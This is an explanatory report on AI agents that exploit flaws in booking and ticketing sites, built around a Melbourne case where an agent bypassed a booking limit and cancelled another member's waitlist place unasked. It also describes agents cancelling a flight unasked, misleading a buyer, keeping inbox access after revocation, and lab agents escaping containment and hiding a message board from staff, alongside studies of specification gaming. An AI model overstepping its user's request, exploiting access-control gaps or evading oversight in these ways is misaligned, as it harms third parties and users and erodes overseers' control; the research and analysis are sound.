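# AI agents that exploit flaws in booking and ticketing sites while running errands

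## What changes when a customer sends an AI agent to make a booking?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task through websites and other tools, choosing its own steps. People first used agents for programming and office work, and now also send them on errands such as booking a fitness class, a restaurant table, a flight or a concert ticket. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a joint body of UK regulators, lists "life admin" such as holiday bookings and policy renewals among the uses that could benefit consumers. The paper described the agents then in use as mostly closely supervised and suited to tasks of a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. That description is now out of date. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer, takes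 actions proactively and was rapidly adopted within months.

A booking errand involves the user who gives the agent its task and the platform (the ticketing, booking or reservation service) that the agent visits. It can also involve people who never agreed to deal with an agent. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice about an agent that had removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while carrying out its user's request. How an agent can do this depends on what happens to a booking between the screen and the server that stores it.

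### From the page to the server

When a customer picks a class and a date on a booking page and presses a button, the browser sends those choices in a request to the platform's server, the computer that holds the timetable and the list of who has a place. A phone app does the same without the web page. The set of requests that the server accepts (show the timetable, book a place, join the waiting list, cancel) is called an API, or application programming interface, and each request has blanks for the details. The server runs whatever checks its programmers wrote, changes the record if the checks pass, and sends back an answer, which the customer sees as a tick or an error message.

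A request to a booking site's server doesn't have to come from the site's booking page. MDN's *Input validation*, part of a reference work for web developers, warns that input can also come from other applications, and that an attacker may bypass the page altogether. A rule therefore applies to everyone only if the platform enforces it on the server, not just on the page.

An imaginary gym lets members book a class up to seven days ahead. Its booking page shows a calendar with the next seven days in black and later dates in grey, and clicking a grey date does nothing. The programmers may have written the seven-day limit into the calendar and nowhere else, although a member would reasonably assume that the gym's system refuses later bookings. In that case, when a request arrives, the server checks that the member has logged in, the class exists and a place is free, then makes the booking whatever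 the date. Years can pass before anyone notices, because the members all use the calendar.

This is a flaw, meaning a gap between what the platform's rules allow and what its servers accept. Exploiting a flaw means using it to get a result that the rules forbid. In MDN's terms, a request for a class forty days away would pass syntactic validation because it contains a real date in the proper format. The gym left out the semantic check, which would test whether the date falls inside the permitted range.

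MDN advises sites to check twice, on the page so that the customer gets an immediate answer, and again on the server before it processes anything. Skipping the server check is common enough that MITRE, a US non-profit, has an entry for it in its catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry, *CWE-602*, covers any server that relies on the customer's side to run a protection meant for the server. It notes that checks on the page are still useful because they give helpful feedback and save the server a little work. They also help with detection, since a request that the page should have stopped may be a sign of an attack. Mondoo's *CWE 602*, a security company's copy of the entry, gives a real example, an e-commerce product that restricted coupon use on the page but did not limit requests for the same coupon on its server.

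### Logging in is not permission

Suppose the gym repairs its date check. A different gap can remain. Logging in settles who is sending a request. An authorisation check settles whether this account may perform this action on this record. Shkedy, in *OWASP API Security Top 10 List 2023 Refresh*, defines authorisation as verifying "that a user is allowed to do what they intend to do". (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software makers; Inon Shkedy helps lead its project on APIs.)

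At the invented gym, a member may cancel only her own booking, while the front desk may cancel anyone's. Members and staff are all properly logged in, so the server must compare the account behind each cancellation request with the owner of the booking to determine whether the request is allowed. If the programmers left out that check, the server will let one member cancel another's booking. Members can't see this flaw on the page, because it shows each of them only her own bookings.

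Flaws of this kind have long been a problem outside the booking trade. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory written with two US agencies, describes them as common and hard to prevent once the software is finished. Each application has its own rules about who may access what, so no standard component can supply the check. In 2019, one such flaw exposed more than 800 million personal financial files at a US financial-services organisation. The advisory's main remedy is to test both identity and permission on every request that changes, deletes or reads sensitive data. A bank has strong reasons to do this, but a gym's software supplier may not think of a waiting list for spin classes as sensitive data.

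### A script and an agent at the same form

Automated booking is much older than AI agents. The familiar kind is the scalping bot, a script that buys scarce tickets or reservations in bulk so that its owner can resell them at a profit. F5's *OWASP Automated Threats*, a security vendor's explainer, describes how the program watches until stock appears, then acts faster than ordinary customers can. The owner decides every step beforehand, so if the site returns an answer that the script has no instruction for, the script repeats itself or stops. A script can exploit a flaw only if a person has already found the flaw and written the exploit into the script.

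The user gives the agent a goal ("get me into the Tuesday evening class") and the language model picks the steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says such systems differ from earlier uses of language models in that they accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously, follow goals and make long-term plans. To make a booking, the agent repeatedly sends a request, reads the answer and uses it to choose the next step. If the class is full, it looks at the waiting list, then at other times, then perhaps at what else the booking system will let it do. An error message that would halt a script gives the agent information it can use to choose another step. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* described the same pattern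 across a run of incidents, most of them far more serious than a gym booking. The agents improvised ways to meet objectives set by humans, and when they met a barrier they kept searching for another way through.

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from its persistence. Someone who wants a table at a full restaurant would like the agent to try the late sitting. But persistence also takes the agent into parts of a booking system that customers never use, where it can find a flaw that nobody told it about.

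The agent may never see the rule. If it uses the invented gym's page through a browser, it sees the grey dates and would have to get around them. If it sends requests straight to the API, it sees no calendar. It requests the class its user named, forty days away, and receives a confirmation. It has then broken the platform's rule, although nothing in the exchange showed that the rule existed.

Booking agents weaken a signal that defenders rely on. MDN treats input that no one could have produced through the page as a strong indication that an attacker is deliberately crafting requests, and MITRE recommends watching for it. An agent running an errand can produce the same input with no hostile person behind it, and the two cases may look identical from the server's log alone.

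### The stated goal and the intended one

Researchers called this sort of behaviour "specification gaming" years before agents made bookings. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had gathered around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled, hitting the same blocks, instead of finishing the race.

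In both cases the designers had left out a condition that seemed too obvious to state. People do the same when they describe errands. "Get me into the class" omits "by the route open to other members" and "without taking anybody's place away", which a human assistant would assume. Krakovna and colleagues saw that the unstated conditions could include computer security. They imagined a traffic-routing task whose designer had assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the routing system had no vulnerabilities for a clever agent to discover. They also expected the problem to grow with ability, since a stronger system can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

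Their definition does not fit bookings perfectly. Flipping the red block left the Lego designers without the stack they wanted, whereas the gym member does get his place in the class, though not in the way he intended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term more loosely, for shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but go against its intention or create security vulnerabilities. Their example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. The Directorate's notice about the gym incident used the term in this looser sense, which is more useful for errands because the agent reaches the stated goal in a way the user did not intend.

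It can be hard to judge, though, whether an agent has done what its user intended. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, which astonished Go experts when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. They say they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones. An agent that books a place at dawn, minutes after somebody cancels, has done well. An agent that books through the missing date check may also delight its user. If it does, and he would have approved the method, the agent has not gamed his instructions, but it has still exploited a flaw. Specification gaming is a mismatch with what the user wanted, while an exploit is a breach of the platform's rules, so an errand can involve either without the other.

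### Four kinds of conduct

Arguments about agents on booking sites often run together four things that have little in common beyond a program sending the requests.

| Conduct | At the invented gym | What the program gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary automation | An agent books a class four days ahead, on a site that permits agents | Nothing |
| Automation that breaks the terms of service | An agent makes the same booking, on a site whose contract with its users forbids automated tools | A clause in a contract |
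| Evasion of bot defences | An agent solves or sidesteps a test meant to keep programs out | A technical barrier against automation |
| Exploiting a flaw | An agent books forty days ahead, or cancels a stranger's place, because the server does not check | A rule that the server fails to enforce |

The rows of the table are separate categories rather than successive steps. For example, an agent can exploit a flaw on a site that welcomes agents and has no bot defences. A reseller's script can also get past all of a ticket seller's bot defences and then buy tickets through a purchase function that works as designed.

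OWASP's *Automated Threats to Web Applications*, a catalogue of ways programs misuse websites, draws a similar distinction. It concentrates on the misuse of valid functions and leaves out attacks that use a tool against a single vulnerability. It lists solving anti-automation tests separately from obtaining scarce goods unfairly. But the catalogue also covers design flaws, including errors in what programmers call business logic, so it doesn't completely separate misuse from flaws. The gym's unenforced seven-day limit would probably count as a design flaw.

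The kind of conduct matters a good deal in court. Computer-misuse law forbids people to enter a computer system, or interfere with what it holds, without authorisation.

### When places run out

When places in a class, seats or restaurant tables are limited, whatever one customer gains by breaking the rules comes from another customer. By contrast, if a shop's server accepts one coupon a hundred times, the shop loses money. An agent can harm other customers without buying anything. OWASP's *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory* describes programs that select and hold items from a limited stock without paying for or confirming them, so that other people cannot buy them. An agent could do this innocently by holding tables at three restaurants while its user decides.

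The Directorate advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking an exercise class fits that description for the user, who is likely to miss a class at worst. But most of the risk falls on strangers, and he has little reason to think of them when he types the request.

Platforms write many of their booking rules to protect other customers. The hypothetical gym has a seven-day limit so that members who plan two months ahead can't fill the class before everyone else has looked at the timetable. The gym loses no money when an agent books past the limit, because it sells the same twenty places at the same price. The agent's booking hurts the member who opens the calendar on the morning booking is supposed to begin and finds the class already full.

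## What happened when an agent was asked to book a gym class in Melbourne?

A man said his AI agent found that a real gym's booking software had both of the imaginary gym's flaws: the server did not enforce the booking window, and it let one member cancel another's reservation. The Australian public broadcaster ABC News published his story on 10 August 2026 and called him only Andrew. The next day, the BBC report *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates* (Tidy, 2026) identified him as Andrew Bird, from Melbourne. Men's Fitness reports that he is head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company, and that the ABC named neither the gym nor its software provider.

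### The agent and its user

Bird was using the open-source agent OpenClaw, which has no language model of its own. The user connects it to one, in this case Anthropic's Claude, and the model chooses the steps while OpenClaw supplies the tools to carry them out. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes it as an agent tool that also connects to messaging services, so a user can text it an errand. Bird had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, according to *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, SigmaLive's reprint of the BBC report.

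Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security says was formerly called ClawdBot and Moltbot. In *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, written for the security company Aikido, Durnas said that in February 2026 Steinberger was joining OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and the project was becoming a foundation. Durnas's first step for running OpenClaw safely was "Don't use it." In Durnas's view, removing the dangerous parts would leave an ordinary chatbot, because the program is useful only when it can do harm.

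### From a class booking to a stranger's place

Bird told the ABC he had been sitting on the couch thinking that booking his morning workouts was a chore, and he asked the agent to take it over, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Minutes later, the agent reported that it had found a way to book him into classes far beyond the gym's limit, according to the ABC report quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). Bird had not asked the agent to get around the limit.

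He was then fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place and told Bird afterwards. He had not asked it to remove anybody, and it could have answered his question without changing anyone's booking. "The API has zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations," the agent wrote, adding that it had tested this on the person at the head of the queue and that the cancellation "actually went through". This moved Bird from fourth to third, but Fox News points out that he got neither a place in the class nor the top spot on the waitlist.

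Bird was alarmed and asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. According to Men's Fitness, the software checked permission when somebody made a reservation or joined a waitlist but apparently not when somebody cancelled. That would explain why the agent could take a stranger off the list but not put them back. The removed member would have to rejoin at the back, the agent told Bird in a message quoted in Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026). It apologised, said it should have used a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing) instead of a live request, and promised not to touch anyone else's spot.

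Finally, Bird asked the agent to write an email warning the software provider. The agent drafted one that explained the vulnerability and suggested fixes, and he approved it before it went out. Bird had described this email months before the ABC report, in a post on Affinda's website (Bird, in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*). In the post, he first presents the email as a sign of the agent's helpfulness, then concedes that he "had to tell it to write that email", although the agent had volunteered the exploit.

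### Where the accounts differ

Axios and Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) report that the agent booked months beyond the limit, while Cyber Daily, Fox News and AusCERT's *Week in review* (2026), a bulletin from an Australian cyber security response team, say weeks. The confusion seems to start with the ABC's article, in which a reader commenting on Schneier's blog found "months" and "several weeks" a few paragraphs apart. Bird's post says months. Either would break the gym's rule. The booking records would show which is right, but nobody outside the software company has seen them.

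It is also unclear how many such bookings the agent made. In the passage Schneier quotes, the agent discovers a way to book, and Bird wrote that it "could" book outside the window. But SigmaLive reported that the agent explained it had manipulated the system to put him into the classes.

Some retellings are wrong. Reed's (2026) headline, *Andrew Bird's OpenClaw Booking Hack Reached No. 1 Waitlist Spot*, gives Bird a position he never held. The title of an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, suggests that Bird lost his own booking, but the summary below it correctly says that another user did. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated.

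The errand most likely happened between early February and early April, though sources give different dates. PBS dates it to August, when the news broke, while the BBC dates it to April. *Incident 1642*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives 30 April, which is probably too late. Bird named his model as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. He wrote his post in the week that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities. *That Mythos Moment*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, places that announcement in early April.

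### One witness

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Bird. The AI Incident Database lists two reports, his own post and the ABC article, which relies on his account and his messages with the agent. Information Age reproduces an ABC image of part of that conversation. If genuine, the image shows what the agent told Bird, but it can't confirm what happened on the gym's server, because a language model can report an action that failed or that it never took.

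The software company could confirm or deny the story from its logs. *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company declined to discuss specific security matters with the ABC. Anthropic did not answer the ABC's request for comment or a later one from the Fox News columnist.

Many readers did not believe it. In a Reddit thread quoted by Information Age, the most upvoted commenter took Bird's claims "with a huge grain of salt" because he sells AI products to businesses. Commenters on Schneier's blog said much the same, and one wanted independent researchers to verify any claim from people with a stake in AI. Bird's post does little to reassure them, because it goes on to argue for desktop agents in companies and concludes that the broad permissions they need are worth granting. He has since deleted the post without explaining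 why, and he declined the BBC's request for an interview.

Bird wrote in his post that the agent *could* cancel other members' reservations and bump them off the waitlist, but not that it did so, a distinction the commenters mostly missed. The stranger who lost a place appears only in the August report, four months later. A sceptic can fairly say that the story grew, but the two versions do not contradict each other. Bird was writing on his employer's website, where he had an obvious reason to leave out that his agent had removed a real person from a list.

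Other details make the report more credible. The post predates the summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had attacked real companies during testing, so Bird did not invent the story to capitalise on them (though he could have tied it to the news about Mythos). The version he told the ABC is also rather unflattering, since his agent harmed a stranger, could not repair the damage and still did not get him into the class. But embarrassing stories can also sell AI. Andrew Kay, a director of systems engineering at the security company Illumio, told Information Age that the large AI companies' disclosures had doubled as "highly effective hype marketing".

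The flaw is plausible, because the published accounts describe a missing authorisation check of a common kind. One of Schneier's commenters reasoned that the gym must have let the bot pose as anyone, and found that hard to believe, but the flaw in the published accounts is more mundane.

Some independent evidence suggests that an agent would use the flaw unprompted. Aikido built a synthetic gym site with the two weaknesses from the press reports and connected it to an April build of OpenClaw running Opus 4.6. The researchers never told the agent to exploit a vulnerability, but it got past the one-week booking limit in nine of ten conversations, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). In five of those nine, it did so after only the first user message. In two conversations, it cancelled another synthetic user's reservation.

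Because Aikido copied the weaknesses from the news coverage, its test cannot confirm that the Melbourne gym had them. The test covered only one build and one site, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, which the researchers thought made refusals less likely. Still, it shows that this model and this agent software will sometimes do both things Bird described. His account is plausible but unverified, and there is less evidence for the removal of the stranger than for the discovery of the flaw.

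### Agent, software or model?

Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, called the case a "textbook alignment failure", meaning that the agent did not act as its user wanted. She told Information Age that the agent took the goal literally, found and exploited a flaw, and then escalated to removing another person. She partly blamed OpenClaw for giving a model tools and the ability to plan over many steps without strong guardrails.

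The agent treated Bird's question about what was possible with the waitlist as permission to try it. Taken literally, the question called for a yes or a no, so "literally" does not seem quite the right word for how the agent read it. The context may have influenced the agent, since it had just told Bird about one way round the gym's rules and his next message asked for another advantage. A human assistant might also have read the question as a request, though most would have checked before removing a stranger's name.

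Kay called the user's goal the trigger, the agent's autonomy the accelerant and the gym system's broken authorisation the vulnerability, and said that good security should have guarded against all three. Shafiabady also put much of the blame on the booking system, saying that the "real risk" lay in fragile infrastructure and that AI had found a hole it did not create. The two experts therefore disagree less than their most quotable lines suggest. A working authorisation check would have protected the person in first place whatever the agent tried, but its absence does not explain why the agent tried a live cancellation without asking. Explaining that requires looking at the agent itself.

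Schneier had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks on "AI genies", and he now expects AI to find and exploit any vulnerability that exists. One gym is too little evidence for that claim, and in Aikido's test, eight of the ten runs did not exploit the cancellation flaw. Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Australian AI safety organisation Gradient Institute, told the ABC more modestly that agents with more autonomy have more chances to choose methods their users did not expect, and that they are being used on software that already has security gaps.

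Steinberger found the episode "pretty fun". He told Information Age that it could happen with "any harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, and that the latest models from the leading companies would usually reject such behaviour. He also said that nobody had specified the model, but Bird's post had identified it as Opus 4.6, and Willison attributed the agent's message to the same model on 10 August.

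Steinberger's second claim is harder to accept in this case because Bird was using Opus 4.6, a model from one of those leading companies that was at most about two months old. In its system card, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic had warned that Opus 4.6 could be "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, taking risky actions without first seeking permission. Newer models may well refuse more often, but that would have to be measured. His first claim is more persuasive, because the model chose the cancellation and another harness with the same access could have carried it out, though the claim also suits Steinberger, who made the harness used here.

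Commentators also disagreed over what to call the event. The ABC's headline called it the first known Australian autonomous cyber attack, and AusCERT repeated the claim with the qualifier "believed to be". SigmaLive wrote that it is not considered a serious attack. Men's Fitness objected to the idea that the AI had "gone rogue", since a user had given it internet access and permission to take live actions. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* called it a petty crime, although it is unsettled who, if anyone, would be legally responsible.

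The Australian Signals Directorate published its official interpretation of the incident on 11 August. It attributes the story to the ABC and mentions no inquiry of its own, so its notice adds no new evidence. The directorate classes the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, and says that the removal achieved the user's task in a way he "didn't explicitly approve" and the agent could not reverse. It lists ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software among the factors that raise such risks, and advises people to review what their agents do.

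The Directorate calls the behaviour specification gaming. The term fits the out-of-window bookings well enough, because they would have given Bird what he asked for in a way he had not considered. It fits the removal less well, because he had asked about the top of the list and ended up third, and the agent itself described the cancellation as a test. There, the agent acted more like a careless engineer who tries out a suspected fault on a live system using a real customer's booking.

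## What other cases are public, and how often do agents break rules on errands?

As of early December 2026, no other public report describes an AI agent that found a flaw in a booking system during an errand and used it against another customer. Agents have cancelled a flight unasked, sent a buyer to the home of a seller who was out, and kept luxury goods from other shoppers for most of a day, but the agent did not discover a flaw by itself in any of those cases. AI companies have disclosed much more serious break-ins, but their agents were taking tests, not running errands. Researchers have also measured how often agents overstep in simulated tasks, but none of this evidence gives a rate for ordinary bookings.

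### Errands on live services

Bird had only asked his agent whether he could move up a waitlist, and it cancelled a stranger's reservation. A traveller reported on X that Instinct, an invite-only assistant that people text and connect to their payment cards, cancelled a flight when asked only to look up its cancellation terms. *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, 2026) retold the post. Passengers may cancel their own flights, so in this case the airline's server had no reason to refuse the request, and the loss fell on the person who had chosen to use the agent.

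The same article describes two restaurant cases. A man in Los Angeles faced a $200 cancellation fee for a reservation he had not authorised. Resy, a restaurant booking platform, temporarily suspended another user's account after Instinct flooded it with reservation attempts. No one has reported that either case involved a flaw, though the unwanted reservation may have kept other diners from getting a table.

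The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, adds that Instinct sent emails without consent during private testing and kept reading inboxes after users had revoked its access. Ignoring a revoked permission sounds closer to the Melbourne case, but the entry's AI-generated summary does not make clear whether the model chose to keep reading or the vendor's software failed to close the connection. If it was the software, this was an ordinary privacy failure that any app could have.

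The best evidence about scarce goods comes from a journalist's test of Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September. When a shopper puts an item in the cart on The RealReal, a luxury resale site, nobody else can buy it for 20 minutes. Most of the site's stock is one of a kind, and the company's rules say the time limit is meant to prevent indefinite holds. Mia Sato of The Verge told Muse to put the ten newest listings from one brand in her cart and to repeat this whenever the holds ran out. According to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026), the ten items stayed unavailable for much of the day, with brief gaps, until Sato ended the test without buying anything.

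The server accepted renewals that defeated the purpose of the limit. This comes close to a flaw in the sense used here, although Sato used a function open to every shopper. She came up with the plan and Muse made the renewals, which would have required a person to return to the site every 20 minutes all day. The test shows that an agent will carry out such an instruction on a live site, but not whether an agent would think of it unprompted or whether any shopper missed a purchase. Still, Yildirim (2026) observes in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* that the test shows how agents can change shopping for customers who don't use them.

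Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, was using Muse, Meta's AI agent, to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realise that anyone was coming. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left with nothing, after a reply from Muse had suggested that Robb was at home. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had gone beyond its permissions. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reported Robb's explanation that a standing message setting had allowed the replies. He had expected Muse to ask him again before anyone visited.

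The later account makes the case less alarming and more typical. Robb gave the agent broad permission once, with a particular purpose in mind, and the agent used it for something he had not expected. The agent does not seem to have broken any platform rule. Its misleading reply to the buyer is harder to excuse, because permission to answer messages does not cover falsely telling people that the seller is in.

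In the best-known OpenClaw mishaps, agents misused access that their users had given them, and most of the damage fell on those users. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave an agent access to his iMessage account in early 2026. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, lost data to an OpenClaw agent after giving it access to her email, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

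Hannah Fry, a British mathematician, deliberately set up an AI agent to fail. Her team built an OpenClaw agent called Cass, gave it a payment card and assigned it tasks that included buying paperclips. *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*, by de Boer, reports that Cass failed every CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) and later fell for a trick that led it to publish its passwords. Claw Times, a news site about OpenClaw that credits The Register, says the team spent more than $100 on fees for running the language model and that Cass bought no paperclips. *AI agent with credit card fails, leaks passwords, and wastes money*, on the aggregator PulseAugur, instead quotes Fry as saying that Cass "spent hundreds of dollars on paper clips". Whichever account is right, Cass was no threat to other customers because it could not get past the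 CAPTCHAs.

(Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon's site, does not belong with these cases, since it concerns access and not a flaw.)

### Laboratory tests that reached outside companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. RMIT University's *Anthropic's Claude hacks outside companies* (2026) puts the total for OpenAI's agents at four organisations. Meta made a similar disclosure that summer.

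These incidents are evidence of what agents tend to do when something blocks their goal. OpenAI's agents had set up a message board inside the company's systems to swap exploits and passwords. Staff wiped the board without knowing it existed, and the agents found another way to communicate within two days, Axios reported.

But the agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Geoff Webb of Monash University told SBS News, in *'Literally terrifying'*, that the model had not decided to attack on its own, since OpenAI had told it to and then failed to contain it. That explanation is probably incomplete, because METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the break-in and concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Even so, a person booking a restaurant table doesn't tell an agent to attack anything, and we can't estimate from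 a hacking test how often the agent would do so anyway.

### Controlled tests

Aikido's imitation gym site, where Claude Opus 4.6 cancelled another user's reservation in two conversations out of ten, is still the closest test to a real booking errand. Because the sample is very small, a standard 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 3% to 56%, so such cancellations could be rare or happen more than half the time in that set-up. The agent got past the booking limit in nine conversations out of ten, which gives an interval from about 55% to nearly 100%. That result is much firmer, and getting past the limit was probably the normal outcome for this model on this site.

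People often mention a 2025 airline test alongside such results, though the behavior it shows is milder. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, one language model plays a customer and another plays the service agent. The agent has a written policy and tools that change a booking database, and a program compares the final state of the database with the expected one. In one task, a distressed customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids, so the correct outcome is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 got the customer the new flight by combining changes that the policy did permit, and the benchmark counted this as a failure.

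Anthropic presented the story in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) as a sign of ability and called the solution legitimate, but acknowledged that in other settings a clever way around an intended constraint could count as gaming the rules. Calling it legitimate seems fair here, because any customer could have taken the same steps and the simulated airline would have been paid for the better ticket. The agent was also working for the airline, whereas Bird's agent worked for the customer. The habit of reading a rule closely for what it leaves out carries over to errands. It is welcome in a travel agent, but not when the omission is a missing security check. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the model does such things.

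*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents that operate a computer through its screen show "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Some of the study's 90 tasks hid a reason for caution in the surrounding material, some gave an ambiguous instruction so that the agent had to guess, and some set a contradictory or impossible goal. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, attempted the tasks on simulated desktops. On average, they showed the behaviour in 80.8% of tasks. Another language model graded the attempts and agreed with human graders about 94% of the time. Instructing the models to be more careful lowered the rate, but a substantial risk remained.

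The researchers identified one failure as a bias towards execution, in which the agent concentrates on how to do something and neglects whether to do it. This describes both the cancelled flight and the cancelled gym reservation fairly well. The 80.8% figure needs careful interpretation because every task contained a trap, while few real errands do, and most of the traps didn't involve a platform's rules or other customers. The figure shows that the models of 2025 seldom stopped where a careful person would have.

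How often agents break rules depends heavily on the model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models in 40 simulated workplace scenarios, where the agent had a performance target and could reach it by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the twelve models fell between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then one of the most capable models available, had the highest rate. These results cast doubt on Steinberger's assurance that the latest models from the leading companies would usually reject such behaviour. The 1.3% rate suggests that some would, but a buyer could not have identified them from their general ability.

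The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, except for Opus 4.6 in Aikido's study. Newer models should be tested separately, because one model's score, good or bad, doesn't reliably predict the next model's.

Even a perfect test of this kind could not establish how often real errands end in an exploit. That rate is the product of three chances: that the platform has a usable flaw, that the agent comes across it, and that the agent then uses it. Aikido planted the flaws in its test, so it measured only what happened afterwards. Nobody has published a figure for how many gyms, restaurants and ticket sellers have such flaws.

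### Why nobody can give a rate

We can't estimate the rate from the number of public cases either. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents, according to Meta's chief executive, whom Yildirim cites. Suppose each of them sends Muse on one errand a week, and one errand in a million ends with an exploit that takes a place from another customer. That would make ten cases a week, or about 520 a year, from one company's agent. The public record for all agents in 2026 contains one case. The true rate may be much lower than one in a million, or almost all cases may go unreported.

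Many cases would probably stay hidden. Laws that require companies to report data breaches or serious AI incidents apply only to harms far more serious than a lost place in a fitness class. Even for the break-in at Hugging Face, the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI", Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told SBS News. Companies also have good reasons to withhold details. Matt Warren, director of RMIT University's cyber security centre, warned that the laboratories' disclosures would show criminals what the models can do. Michael Freeman of the security company Armis told Bloomberg that customers had suffered breaches through OpenClaw, but gave no details.

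Often a platform will not know that an agent has exploited its site. Harvey and Youssef report in *'Never bring a knife to a gunfight'* that Anthropic, which runs its own tests and keeps their logs, found its three break-ins only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Asked in the same article whether such things were happening elsewhere, Germaine Tan Shu Ting of the security company Darktrace said, "We will never know." A small booking company has less reason than Anthropic to look and fewer people to do it.

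A platform that notices an agent's activity may misread it. In October, the software engineer Alex Wennerberg was trying out Instinct when more than 20 listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay concluded that an intruder had got in, removed the listings, reset his password and advised him to consider running antivirus software, he told Gazetteer SF in *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like 'complete anarchy'* (2026). eBay presumably recorded the episode as a stolen account. A platform could just as easily record an agent's exploit as customer error.

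The people involved have little reason to report these cases. A member whose agent books him into a class forty days ahead has the place he wanted, and if he reported the booking he would lose that place and perhaps his account. A member who loses her reservation sees only that it is gone, and will probably blame the app or her own memory. The stranger in the Melbourne case has never spoken publicly and may not know that an agent was involved.

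Journalists then choose from what is left. They favour stories with a villain or a joke, and they find many on X, where the early users of an assistant like Instinct tend to work in technology. Sometimes they create the case themselves, as Sato did at The RealReal, which said it was strengthening its bot defences after The Verge's findings. Some problems become public only through leaks or reporting from inside a company. TechCentral's *Meta's new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) says that Meta staff had reported before the launch that Muse got round guardrails and exposed users' photos.

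Press coverage can also make failures look more common than they are, because successful bookings rarely get reported. After listing Instinct's three mishaps, Direct Message News writes, "These are not edge cases. They are the product." Three posts are not enough to support that claim without some idea of how many bookings went smoothly.

### What an incident record would need

Public databases could narrow the gap, but their entries leave out the facts that matter most for errands. The OECD monitor's summary of the Melbourne case names the model, Claude, but not OpenClaw. Its summary on Instinct names the assistant's developer but no model. Readers therefore can't compare the two to find out whether a particular model or agent caused more trouble.

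A useful entry on an errand would record at least the following.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
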